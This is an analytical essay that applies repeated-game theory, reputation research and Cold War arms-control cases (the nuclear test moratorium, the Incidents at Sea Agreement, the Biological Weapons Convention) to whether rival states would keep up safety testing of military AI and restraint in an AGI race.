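Theory allows both restraint and its absence, so we have to look at what players actually do. In experiments, people play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a computer decides at random, with known odds, whether there will be another. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, in their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016; published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018).

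Participants in these experiments play the whole repeated game many times, usually against a new partner each time. The table shows the share of people predicted to cooperate in the first round, based on Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates. The predictions are for a game in which the temptation to defect, relative to the gains from cooperating, is half as strong as in the testing game.

| Experience | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
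|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the chance of another round. As that chance goes from its lowest to its highest level, the predicted cooperation rate rises by about 61 percentage points for people playing their fifteenth game, but by less than 15 points for people playing their first.

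Governments are like the beginners in this respect. The United States and China can't replay their rivalry fourteen times against new opponents to see what works. Their officials can study earlier rivalries, but they may learn much more slowly than someone who finishes a game in a few minutes.

Players cooperated more often when the discount factor was high enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, though many still defected. In the seventh game, 49 per cent cooperated in the opening round when it was high enough, against 14 per cent when it was too low.

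Much of the remaining variation comes from the loss a player suffers if it cooperates and the other defects, which the threshold leaves out. The formula (T − R)/(T − P) assumes that each side is sure of the other's strategy. Suppose instead that State A thinks State B is equally likely to follow the trigger strategy or to skip every year. Testing at the start now risks a payoff of 0, and is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.6 instead of 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that, in the seventh game, cooperation is 56 per cent where this stricter requirement is met and 16 per cent where it isn't. Narrowly meeting the requirement isn't enough for high rates of cooperation, which occur only when conditions are very favourable to it.

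One of the pooled experiments, by Kagel and Schley, has the same relative payoffs as the yearly testing game and a 75 per cent chance of another round, which is well above both thresholds. By the seventh game, a little over half of the players cooperated in the first round.

Experiments also support, though less firmly, the idea that players cooperate more when they don't know which round is the last. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) compared games of uncertain length with games of known length that lasted equally long on average, and found more cooperation when the length was uncertain. Lugovskyy and colleagues found no such difference in a game about contributing to a common fund, although contributions fell further towards the end when players knew when it would come. Reuben and Suetens let players make their choice depend on whether the round was the last,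 and players defected more often if it was. This suggests that people cooperate largely because they want the other side to cooperate later, which is also the motive one would expect between hostile states.

Errors change how people retaliate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran games in which the computer reversed about one choice in eight, so a player who meant to cooperate sometimes appeared to defect. Many participants waited for two or three apparent defections before they retaliated, or went back to cooperating after a while. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's comparison, strategies this patient or forgiving account for 74 per cent of play in games with errors and 47 per cent in games without them.

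That seems sensible for states with poor intelligence about each other, but waiting for a second suspicious year before responding gives a real cheater another year at 5, just as a longer detection delay does.

The players were all individuals risking small sums, and none could damage an opponent's ability to play the next round. The experiments are fairly good evidence that the repeated-game mechanism is real, but much weaker evidence about how often rival powers would use it.

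### Lasting terms are worth fighting over

The testing game has only one way to cooperate, but states that want to restrain military AI would have to choose among many. They could require a minimum number of hours of realistic trials, forbid certain systems until both sides understand them better, or limit how many units either may field before a review. A state with skilled test engineers and few drones would prefer some of these rules to others, and its rival might rank them in the opposite order.

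Fearon argues that nearly all international cooperation has two stages. States first bargain over which agreement to make, then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma in keeping it. A long shadow of the future helps them keep an agreement but can make it harder to reach one.

In his model, two agreements are possible. Both states prefer either one to no agreement, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and until one of them does, both are worse off for having no agreement.

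When the states care a great deal about the future, holding out for slightly better terms becomes more attractive. Those terms are worth more because the winner will enjoy them for longer. Delay also matters relatively less, since a government that values next year almost as much as this one doesn't much mind if cooperation begins a year late.

In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and both states discount the future at 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree and have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within the first year. His formula implies that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, the average rises to two years and the chance of agreeing within the first year falls to 39 per cent. At 2 per cent, the average is five years.

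The delay can be far longer if neither state knows how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is then the only way for a state to show that it does well enough without one. In a version of the model with this uncertainty and a larger stake in the terms, the average delay is about 11 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and about 22 years at 5 per cent.

Unequal terms are also harder to enforce. Suppose the rule that State B prefers puts most of the burden of testing on State A, so that under mutual restraint State A gets 2 a year and State B gets 4. If the payoffs from skipping stay the same, State A needs a discount factor of 0.75 to keep the agreement, while State B needs only 0.25. If the terms are too unequal, the disadvantaged state will do better by skipping, and the agreement will fail.

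Fearon cites studies of trade, finance and arms talks in which governments got stuck on terms more often than on fear of cheating. Putnam and Bayne, for instance, found little sign that such fear had hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. But Fearon cautions that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they think unenforceable, so the talks available for study are mostly those in which cheating looked manageable. The lack of serious negotiations over AI testing, where a rival can see so little, might therefore reflect fear of cheating.

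The model also restricts states to two possible agreements. If states can instead offer compromises of any size and know each other's interests, standard bargaining models predict that they will agree immediately, whatever the discount rate. If they don't know each other's interests, long delays are again possible, though not in every equilibrium. Fearon therefore claims only that a long future makes some standoffs longer.

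The effect should be strongest where terms will bind for decades. A permanent limit on each country's computing capacity would give both sides reason to hold out much longer for better terms. AI changes quickly, so a rule for testing this year's drone swarms may be obsolete in five years, and neither side gains much by holding out for a better version. Negotiators might do better to begin with rules that expire, as long as both sides expect to negotiate a successor and don't treat the expiry date as the end of cooperation.

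### When winning now brings strength later

The states in Fearon's model still want to cooperate and disagree only about how. More troubling, economists who study conflict have found that a longer future can make cooperation itself less attractive.

The testing game has the same payoffs every year (5, 3, 1 and 0), even if State A cheated the year before. But in real contests, the winner can often use what it has won in the next contest. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, model a conflict that continues over time and find that waste increases with how much the parties value the future, how fast their resources can grow, and how effective conflict is.

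*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) extends the point to war. Fighting is destructive, so in the short run both sides would do better to settle. But settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage, so war becomes more likely as the two sides place more weight on the future. This can happen even when both sides are rational and neither is mistaken about the other.

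In a hypothetical example, two states split benefits of 10 a year equally, but each spends 2 a year arming against the other, so peace is worth 3 a year to each. If they fight, both get nothing this year, and the damage reduces the total benefits to 8 a year from next year on. The winner then gets all 8 and no longer needs to arm, while the loser gets nothing. With an even chance of winning, each state expects an average of 4 a year after the war.

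Peace is worth 3/(1 − δ) and war is worth 4δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight a government gives the future. War is therefore better for both governments whenever they care enough about the future that δ is above 0.75. Risk-averse leaders would need a larger advantage before they fought, and a more destructive war would change the result. Laboratory subjects playing games of this kind have also fought more when the game was more likely to continue.

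The same thing can happen in the testing game if a lead lasts. Suppose a state that skips alone for one year gains a permanent advantage, perhaps because it collects operational data that its rival can't get. The advantage is worth an extra b to it in every later year, even after the rival starts to skip too. Its payoff after retaliation is now 1 + b instead of 1, so restraint now requires a discount factor of at least 2/(4 − b).

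If b is 0, the threshold is the familiar 0.5. It rises to 0.67 when b is 1 and to 0.8 when b is 1.5. When b is 2, the threshold reaches 1, so restraint fails for every state that discounts the future at all. If b is above 2, the state that skipped is better off than under mutual restraint even while its rival punishes it, and the more it cares about the future, the more it gains from skipping. Both states can see this, so both skip and neither gets the lead.

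Which argument applies therefore depends largely on how effective retaliation would still be. If a rival can copy a new drone or piece of targeting software within a year or two, an early lead soon fades. A longer future then makes restraint easier to enforce, as Axelrod and Keohane expect, and the main difficulty is agreeing on terms and detecting breaches. But if better AI helps a state build even better AI, b could grow from year to year, and a government with a long horizon might have the strongest reason to skip its tests now.

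## Reputation for restraint and the record of past arms rivalries

Retaliation is a weak deterrent when a cheater keeps its lead or hides its breach for years. A state may still have a reason to test its systems fully, because it wants its rival to keep trusting its promises.

*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines a reputation as a belief about an actor's traits or behavioural tendencies, based on its past behaviour. Observers can hold different beliefs, so a state can have one reputation in Beijing and another in London. Game theorists use the word "type" for the lasting facts about a player that others can't see directly. A state's type might include how much its leaders fear an accident, or how reluctant they are to break an agreement. A reputation for restraint is a rival's belief, based on the state's past conduct, that it is of a careful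 or honest type.

Unlike a threat to punish, reputation depends on uncertainty. In the yearly testing game with trigger strategies, both states know everything about each other from the start. State A tests this year because State B would otherwise skip next year, and State B learns nothing about State A from seeing it test. If State B is instead unsure what kind of state it faces, each year of testing gives it evidence, as does a breach. After a breach, State B may stop testing because it expects State A to skip again, even if it has no wish to punish. Other governments can draw the same conclusion and refuse to make agreements with State A.

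### A small doubt about the other side

In the ten-year testing game, restraint unravelled because each state was certain that the other would follow its own interest to the end. Fudenberg and Maskin showed how doubt on both sides can prevent this. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) show that doubt on one side can be enough, and explain why a state that is only pretending to be trustworthy would keep pretending.

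Suppose State B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that State A always plays tit-for-tat, copying whatever State B did the year before. In fact, State A cares only about its own payoffs. Both know how many years remain, and each adds up its yearly payoffs without discounting later ones.

If State A skips the year after State B tested, it reveals that it is self-interested, since a tit-for-tat player would never do that. State B then knows that it faces a self-interested rival in a game with a known last year. By backward induction, both states skip every remaining year and receive 1 a year each.

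State B has good reason to try testing. As in Fudenberg and Maskin's argument, it can test until State A first skips, then skip every year after that, so it risks only one year with a payoff of 0. With n years left, State B can expect a total of at least 1.2n − 0.9, which is more than the n it would get from mutual skipping whenever at least five years remain.

State A can share in these gains by behaving like a tit-for-tat player. If it does, the two states' totals never end up more than 5 apart, so a long run of good years for State B is also good for State A. If State A skipped, it would gain an extra 2 this year but lose those good years. With these payoffs, the formula that Kreps and colleagues derive implies that State A keeps imitating tit-for-tat whenever more than 2 + 6/p years remain, where p is the probability State B assigns to State A being a tit-for-tat player. If p is 10 per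 cent, State A keeps imitating tit-for-tat whenever more than 62 years remain.

If we also exclude equilibria that leave both states worse off than another equilibrium would, neither state skips while more than 63 years remain, however long the rivalry lasts. A rivalry known to last 100 years therefore begins with at least 37 years of restraint, and one known to last 200 years with at least 137.

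These bounds can overstate how long defection would last. In one of Kreps and colleagues' examples, the bound allows for defection in the last ten rounds, but it would occur only in the last one. Still, even if State B thinks there is a 50% chance that State A will play tit-for-tat, the formula allows for defection in the last 14 years, so this argument can't guarantee any cooperation in a rivalry known to end in ten years.

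The pretence can continue after the rival has seen through it. State B may know that State A is bluffing, but as long as State A isn't sure that State B knows, State A keeps testing in the hope of deceiving State B. State B plays along because it profits too. Andreoni and Miller tested the basic model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appears to predict behaviour well.

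Kreps and colleagues have another version that fits military AI better, since governments don't play tit-for-tat mechanically. In it, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone. A state that greatly fears accidents has this preference, because it would rather test its systems than skip testing as long as its rival tests too. Both states can then cooperate until the last few rounds, each avoiding any breach that would reveal that it prefers to defect alone.

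This result is weaker, though. Each state must have doubts about the other, because if everybody knows that one state would always be tempted to skip, both skip throughout. Even mutual doubt only makes restraint possible. Each state must also expect the other to show restraint, and without that expectation, two states with the same doubts could skip from the start.

### Do governments judge rivals by their past?

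These models assume that players learn from each other's conduct. Researchers disagree about whether governments learn in the same way, and nearly all the research concerns resolve, a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants. President Truman, for example, defended intervention in Korea partly by arguing that doing nothing would invite aggression elsewhere.

In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer (1996) studied three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina. His theory draws on the psychological idea that people tend to explain conduct they dislike by the other person's character, and conduct they like by circumstances. When an adversary backs down, leaders are pleased and attribute it to the situation rather than to weakness. When it stands firm, they blame its character. In this theory, an adversary can therefore earn a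 reputation for resolve but not for lacking it.

With allies, the bias works the other way. A state gets little credit for defending its ally but looks weak if it fails to. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, an overview from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, recounts Dale Copeland's objection that a long-standing ally may count as part of one's own team, so the bias could work in the ally's favour.

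Mercer's theory implies that hostile states could easily lose a reputation for safety restraint but hardly ever earn one. If a rival kept its promise to run safety tests, leaders would attribute this to circumstances because the behavior was welcome. They might think the rival was short of money or feared being caught. If it broke the promise, they would attribute that to its character.

In the 2001 doctoral thesis *What causes credibility?*, Press used American and British archives to study how leaders judged Soviet threats in the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down. If leaders judged threats by past conduct, Soviet threats should have become less credible, but they became more so. Press concludes that leaders looked at the current balance of power and the interests at stake. Even so, American and British leaders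 worried constantly about their own reputations. In later work on the 1930s, Press argues that German leaders likewise believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue in *Revisiting Reputation* that this research missed the effects of reputation because it focused on what officials said during crises. When a state backs down, other states conclude that it cares little about the issue. By the time a later crisis begins, their officials may discuss only how much the state cares, without mentioning the retreat that formed their view. Crises also produce new information, such as troop movements, that draws attention away from past behavior. Argentina's leaders discussed Britain's retreats at Suez and in Rhodesia before they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, so a historian who studied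 only the weeks after the invasion would have missed those discussions.

They therefore counted how often states faced new challenges, using a dataset of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. In their main measure, a state gets a bad reputation by yielding in a dispute without using force, and a good one by using force and winning. Both reputations fade to nothing over ten years. The comparisons below allow for differences in military strength, distance, alliances, type of government and how often the target had been in disputes.

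| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not in ten years | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge also over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
| No victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% more likely |

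A change of leader made no clear difference, but reputation did not carry over well between issues. Yielding in a dispute that wasn't about territory had a much smaller effect on later challenges over territory, and the effect was not statistically significant at the usual level.

These results are strong evidence that past conduct predicts later challenges, but weaker evidence that reputation causes them. A government in temporary trouble may yield this year and attract a challenge next year because it is still in trouble. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for lasting differences between pairs of countries, and the effect of yielding survives, but that control can't account for a temporary weakness that rivals could see and the data don't record. The evidence that a good reputation helps is also less secure, because the effect disappears unless the analysis controls for how many disputes the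 target had been in.

Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), see newer books as an important step towards agreement that reputation matters. Yarhi-Milo is hardly neutral in this dispute, but NIDS reaches a similar view. The more useful question now is when a reputation forms and what it is about. Jervis and colleagues complain that the field has focused on resolve and neglected other kinds of reputation.

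### Earning trust for work that others cannot see

A reputation for resolve can conflict with a reputation for restraint. A government may refuse to slow a weapons programme because it fears looking weak, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo provide some support for that fear. But a reputation for resolve can also support restraint, because a rival is less likely to skip its tests if it believes the other side will retaliate even if doing so hurts its own interests.

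Evidence about honesty is more directly relevant. Researchers have found that states can have reputations for honesty and that reputation matters in lending to governments and in economic sanctions, as War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* points out. But Dafoe and colleagues note that many kinds of reputation depend on how publicly others can observe an action. A lender knows when a government misses a debt payment, while a rival can rarely observe a safety test.

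The circumstances of a breach also affect what others can learn from it. LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue in *How International Reputation Matters* that a broken alliance commitment is useful evidence about a state's future behavior only if it separates reliable states from unreliable ones. If any government would have skipped its tests during a war, a state that did so has revealed little about what it would do in peacetime.

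A state's reputation for care grows slowly when its rival cannot see the work. Suppose a careful state has a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure that its rival can see, while a state that skips its tests has a 20 per cent chance. State B initially thinks State A is equally likely to be either. After five years without a visible failure, State B should put the chance that State A is careful at 70 per cent. One failure in the sixth year would reduce this to 37 per cent, below the initial 50 per cent, even if State A had done every test.

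If State B can inspect its rival, and its inspections catch a careless state in four years out of five and wrongly accuse a careful one in 5 per cent of years, two years without an accusation raise its confidence that the rival is careful from 50 to 96 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that better inspection builds more trust than a long record nobody can check. When a rival can see only the failures, a state may also find it easier to hide them than to prevent them.

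### Three Cold War cases

The nuclear test moratorium, the agreement on incidents at sea and the ban on biological weapons differ sharply in how easily each superpower could detect a breach by the other. They can therefore show how governments reacted when they detected a breach and what happened when they could not be sure of one. Because all three cases involve the same two superpowers, they can't show how often restraint survives between rivals. The cases also differ in how much each side stood to gain by cheating, so the ease of detecting a breach can't alone explain the results.

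Other cases would have given a different impression. In 1998, for example, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about safety at sea and in the air, but a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft still collided in April 2001.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

Nuclear tests improve weapons, but in the 1950s they also spread radioactive fallout far beyond the countries conducting them. Stopping the tests therefore meant accepting slower weapons development to reduce this danger. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop, just after finishing a long series of tests, but it resumed that autumn because the United States and Britain had continued testing. The Western powers stopped at the end of October, when treaty talks opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November, and then none of the three countries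 tested for almost three years.

The two sides had no treaty, but Moscow promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to test again and would give notice first, but it still set off no nuclear explosion of military size. Each side in effect made its restraint conditional on the other's, much as in the repeated testing game.

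Either side could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from its fallout. Small underground tests were harder to identify because their tremors resembled those of earthquakes, and during the talks American scientists concluded that they had underestimated this problem. Preparations for a test were even easier to hide. The Soviet Union secretly prepared a large new series of tests, announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and set off the first bomb two days later. More than 50 nuclear explosions followed in just over two months, including the largest in history.

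The United States had also taken advantage of the moratorium's unclear limits. Scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields to check that weapons wouldn't explode by accident. These experiments probably made everybody safer, but a Soviet observer who discovered them might reasonably have taken them for cheating. Rivals restraining AI could face the same problem if tests meant to make a system safer also reveal how to make it more powerful.

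The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but did not start a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March of that year, President Kennedy cited the Soviet Union's secret preparations and said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The Soviet Union's reputation seems to have influenced his position, although Press finds that leaders in those years ignored past Soviet conduct when judging Soviet threats. Governments may remember a rival's broken promises even if they forget its bluffs. But Kennedy was also defending new tests to a worried public, so he had reason to stress Soviet bad faith.

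The damage to Soviet credibility was limited. In June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't, and that August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union returned to restraint on the tests each could monitor, but the treaty left out underground tests, which the parties could not reliably verify without inspections they had failed to agree on.

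Self-interest explains much of the moratorium. Both sides had just finished large test series and had results to study, so they lost little by pausing for the first year. The United States had carried out far more tests than the Soviet Union and stood to keep its lead if both stopped. As the moratorium wore on, each side accumulated new designs it wanted to try and was more tempted to resume testing.

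The expectation of further dealings probably helped too, since each government kept watching the other and Eisenhower held back even after declaring himself free to test. It did not prevent the breach. Soviet leaders could hardly have doubted that the United States would respond, but they evidently thought a long series of tests, begun before the Americans were ready, was worth the response.

### Incidents at sea

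In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, aircraft flew low over ships, and crews aimed guns in mock attacks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying close to an American aircraft carrier.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972, required ships to stay clear of each other and banned simulated attacks. Each navy gave up some ability to intimidate the other and to watch it from very close by, but no ships or weapons.

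Breaches were detected almost immediately because the crew of a harassed ship could see them happen, and often photographed them. The ship's government could complain through the naval attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to go over incidents. A captain could also retaliate by harassing the other side's ships.

The agreement renewed automatically every three years unless one side withdrew. Both sides kept it going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and through the tense early 1980s, when other contacts between them suffered. Serious incidents became rarer but did not stop. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea to assert a right of passage that Moscow disputed. The two governments settled the dispute in 1989 with a joint statement on the rules of passage.

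Repeated dealings help to explain this record. The same navies met constantly, often with the same kinds of ship, so an officer who ignored the rules could expect similar treatment soon. At the annual meetings, each side also heard what the other thought had happened, so a mistake did not have to count as a breach. In repeated-game terms, the navies did not wait long for the next round or for evidence about the previous one.

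Still, neither side had much to gain from cheating. A collision could sink one's own ship or start an unwanted war, and once both navies expected certain rules to apply, each usually did better by following them. That resembles the coordination version of the testing game more than the prisoner's dilemma. The agreement also barely covered submerged submarines, for which secrecy was very valuable. In March 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in the Sea of Japan.

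The case is encouraging for rules about how military AI behaves in encounters, such as how close an autonomous vessel may come to a crewed ship, because the other side would be there to see the behavior. It offers less support for promises about how thoroughly each side tests the vessel's software at home, where the other side is not watching and the temptation to skip tests is greater.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

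President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It allows research for protection and other peaceful purposes, and it does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

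The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. The same laboratories and fermenters can make medicines or weapons, so even a visitor might not have recognised what they were for.

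In April 1979 an accident exposed part of the Soviet biological weapons programme when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States accused it of a possible breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but scientists outside the Soviet Union disagreed for years about whether the Soviet explanation could be true. Proof of the larger programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, about two decades after the Soviet Union had signed the convention.

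The United States responded mildly to the discovery that the Soviet Union was cheating. It complained, spent more on defences against biological weapons and, after Pasechnik's defection, joined Britain in privately pressing Soviet leaders to end the programme. It did not bring back its own biological weapons. Nixon's advisers had judged that these had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, and the United States did not want to advertise a cheap means of mass killing to poorer states. American restraint therefore rested mostly on self-interest.

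For the same reason, retaliation in kind was not much of a threat. The Soviet Union could expect to deal with the United States for decades, but that gives little reason for restraint if the other side probably won't find out and has no good way to punish the violation if it does. Soviet leaders did have reason to fear embarrassment and harm to other agreements, but they still ran the programme for years, so they evidently thought it was worth the risk.

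The Americans gained little trust by keeping their word. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American programme had continued in greater secrecy. This is one man's recollection, and people in a secret weapons programme had every reason to believe that the Americans had one too. But it fits Mercer's theory that leaders don't attribute a rival's good conduct to good character. It also fits the simpler explanation that Soviet officials had no reliable way to check whether the American programme had ended.

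A country with a bad reputation could still reach agreements on other matters. In December 1987, while still accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, the United States signed a treaty with it requiring both countries to destroy their intermediate- and shorter-range ground-launched missiles. American officials did not have to trust the Soviets, because the treaty let them send inspectors to missile sites. Verifying tests of autonomous weapons would be harder than counting missiles, because a rival would have to be able to confirm that the tests had taken place without learning how to defeat the weapon.

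## Races of unknown length that stop when someone wins

During the Cold War, neither superpower expected a nuclear test or a near-collision at sea to end the rivalry for good. AGI might end a great-power rivalry for good, though nobody knows in which year that would happen.

Such an ending weakens restraint because the rivalry may be over before a punishment takes effect and because a state that cheats may win the prize. To see the first effect on its own, suppose that the rivalry may stop in any year but nobody wins anything when it does.

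### A rivalry that may simply stop

If the race has a probability h of ending each year, a government that would otherwise weight next year's payoffs by 0.95 has an effective discount factor of 0.95 × (1 − h).

Leaders probably think more readily about the next five years than about h, the yearly chance that the rivalry ends. If they see a 10 per cent chance that it ends within five years, and h is the same each year, then h is about 2 per cent and the effective discount factor is about 0.93. If they see a 90 per cent chance, h is about 37 per cent and the effective discount factor is about 0.60.

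In the yearly testing game, restraint requires 0.5 when a state notices cheating by the following year and 0.71 when detection takes two years, so even 0.60 is enough in the first case but not in the second. The table gives the highest chance of an end within five years at which trigger strategies can still sustain restraint.

| Years before the rival notices | Discount factor needed | Highest chance of an end within five years |
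|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 9% |

If a rival is slow to notice skipped tests, a government has reason to keep testing its own systems fully only when the race is much less likely to end soon. For example, a government that thinks the race has an even chance of ending within five years still has reason to test fully if its rival would notice skipped tests within two years, but not if the rival would take four.

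Short timelines therefore don't destroy restraint by themselves. They matter more when the end of the rivalry also hands somebody a prize.

### RAND's two worlds

In the one-shot model by Abraham and colleagues, exactly one of two states gets AGI. The winner receives A, and the loser receives B, which covers whatever it gains from using the winner's technology. If both states choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower state wins with probability x, less than one half. If either state accelerates, both lose c, whoever wins, because the AGI is riskier.

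In an invented example, the prize is 100, the loser gets nothing, x is 0.25 and c is 10. The table shows the expected payoffs, with State A's first.

| | State B keeps to the baseline | State B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps to the baseline** | 50, 50 | 15, 65 |
| **State A accelerates** | 65, 15 | 40, 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, which adds 25 to its expected payoff, while accelerating subtracts only 10. In general, the dilemma arises when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If c were 30, the game would be a coordination game, the second of the two "worlds" that Abraham and colleagues describe.

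Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in both worlds because a second state that accelerates adds nothing to the shared risk. Once State A has accelerated, holding back would lower State B's chance of winning without making the world safer.

### A prize that may arrive in any round

In the same report's second model, called the temporal race, the states choose again in every round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round and the race continues. Otherwise, AGI arrives, the states receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the race ends.

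Until someone wins, the states get some benefit from ordinary progress in AI. Each receives C in a round where both keep to the baseline and D in a round where both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it receives F and the other receives E. To continue the example, let C be 3, D be 1, E be 0 and F be 4. A state therefore gets the most from a round by accelerating alone, but both states do better when neither accelerates than when both do, as in the testing game.

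If each state must choose its pace at the start and keep it until AGI arrives, restraint fails in this example however distant AGI is. A state that accelerates against a restrained rival gets 4 instead of 3 in every round before AGI arrives, and 65 instead of 50 at the end.

Now let the states remember, and suppose both follow a trigger strategy in which a single breach leads them to accelerate for good. The expected number of rounds before AGI arrives is p/(1 − p), so permanent restraint is worth

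0.5(A + B) + [p/(1 − p)]C.

Suppose State A breaks this arrangement. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives at once, while State A still has the better odds. With probability p, it does not arrive. State A then collects F for the round, and from the next round on both states accelerate, with even odds of winning, interim payoffs of D and the cost c waiting at the end. Altogether, the breach is worth

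0.5(A + B) − c + [p/(1 − p)]D + (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

Restraint holds if the first value is greater than the second, which simplifies to

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side shows what the cheater loses. Cheating exposes the cheater to the harm from risky AGI, because someone will now be accelerating when AGI arrives, and ends the benefits of mutual restraint in all the rounds before then. The right side shows what the cheater gains, which is better odds of winning and higher interim payoffs for one round.

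If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side in the example is 10 + 18, or 28, and the right side is 2.5 + 2.7, or 5.2, so restraint holds comfortably. It fails once the chance passes about 44 per cent a round.

The prize of 100 counts for only 2.5 in the calculation because a cheater has better odds for just one round before its rival catches up, and AGI will probably not arrive in that round. Restraint can therefore survive even a very valuable prize if the prize is unlikely to arrive in any one round. With a 10 per cent chance of arrival per round, restraint survives until the prize reaches about 1,010. The limit is about 310 at 20 per cent and about 82,000 at 1 per cent.

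Restraint depends on the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing, A − B. A prize of 1,100 destroys restraint if the loser gets nothing, but not if the loser can copy the technology and get 1,000. Abraham and colleagues raise the possibility that the second mover does as well as the first, or better.

### Head starts that last

Three features of this model favour restraint. The rival notices a breach by the next round, a cheater's head start disappears as soon as the rival accelerates too, and racing does not bring AGI any sooner. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if states can detect cheating. They also suggest letting p change over time.

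The model has no separate discount factor either, so a state values a victory in thirty years as highly as one tomorrow. The table below shows how much these assumptions matter. Each figure is the largest prize at which restraint holds in the example, starting from an arrival chance of 10 per cent a round. The last column applies to states that value a payoff in the next round at 0.95 times the same payoff now.

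| Assumption | No discounting | Next round valued at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the RAND model | 1,010 | 660 |
| The rival notices only after four rounds | 220 | 130 |
| Acceleration by either state doubles the arrival chance | 610 | 170 |
| A one-round head start improves the cheater's odds until AGI arrives | 100 | 96 |

If acceleration brings AGI sooner, cheating makes the cheater more likely to win during the one round when it has better odds, but also shortens the period in which both states enjoy the interim benefits. For states that don't discount the future, the second effect outweighs the first when the prize is below about 210, so faster arrival makes restraint easier. When the prize is larger, faster arrival makes restraint harder.

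Impatient states also have reason to accelerate because they want the prize soon. If the prize exceeds about 330, they prefer mutual acceleration to mutual restraint, despite the added danger. An agreement to slow down would then fail even without cheating, because neither government would want it.

A lasting head start makes restraint even harder. The cheater keeps a 75 per cent chance of winning however long the race continues, so a low chance of someone winning in any given round no longer helps sustain restraint. A lasting head start seems at least as realistic as one that vanishes after one round, because a laboratory that trains a better model this year keeps the data, the staff and any research the model speeds up.

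Assuming a fixed arrival chance also hides a version of the last-round problem. Suppose both governments in the original example know that the arrival chance will stay above 44 per cent a year from 2035 on. The threat to accelerate will then no longer deter either of them, so both will accelerate in 2035 and, by backward induction, in every year before it. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is therefore not enough to sustain restraint. The governments must also be unsure when the arrival chance will become too high for the threat to deter them, or believe that it never will.

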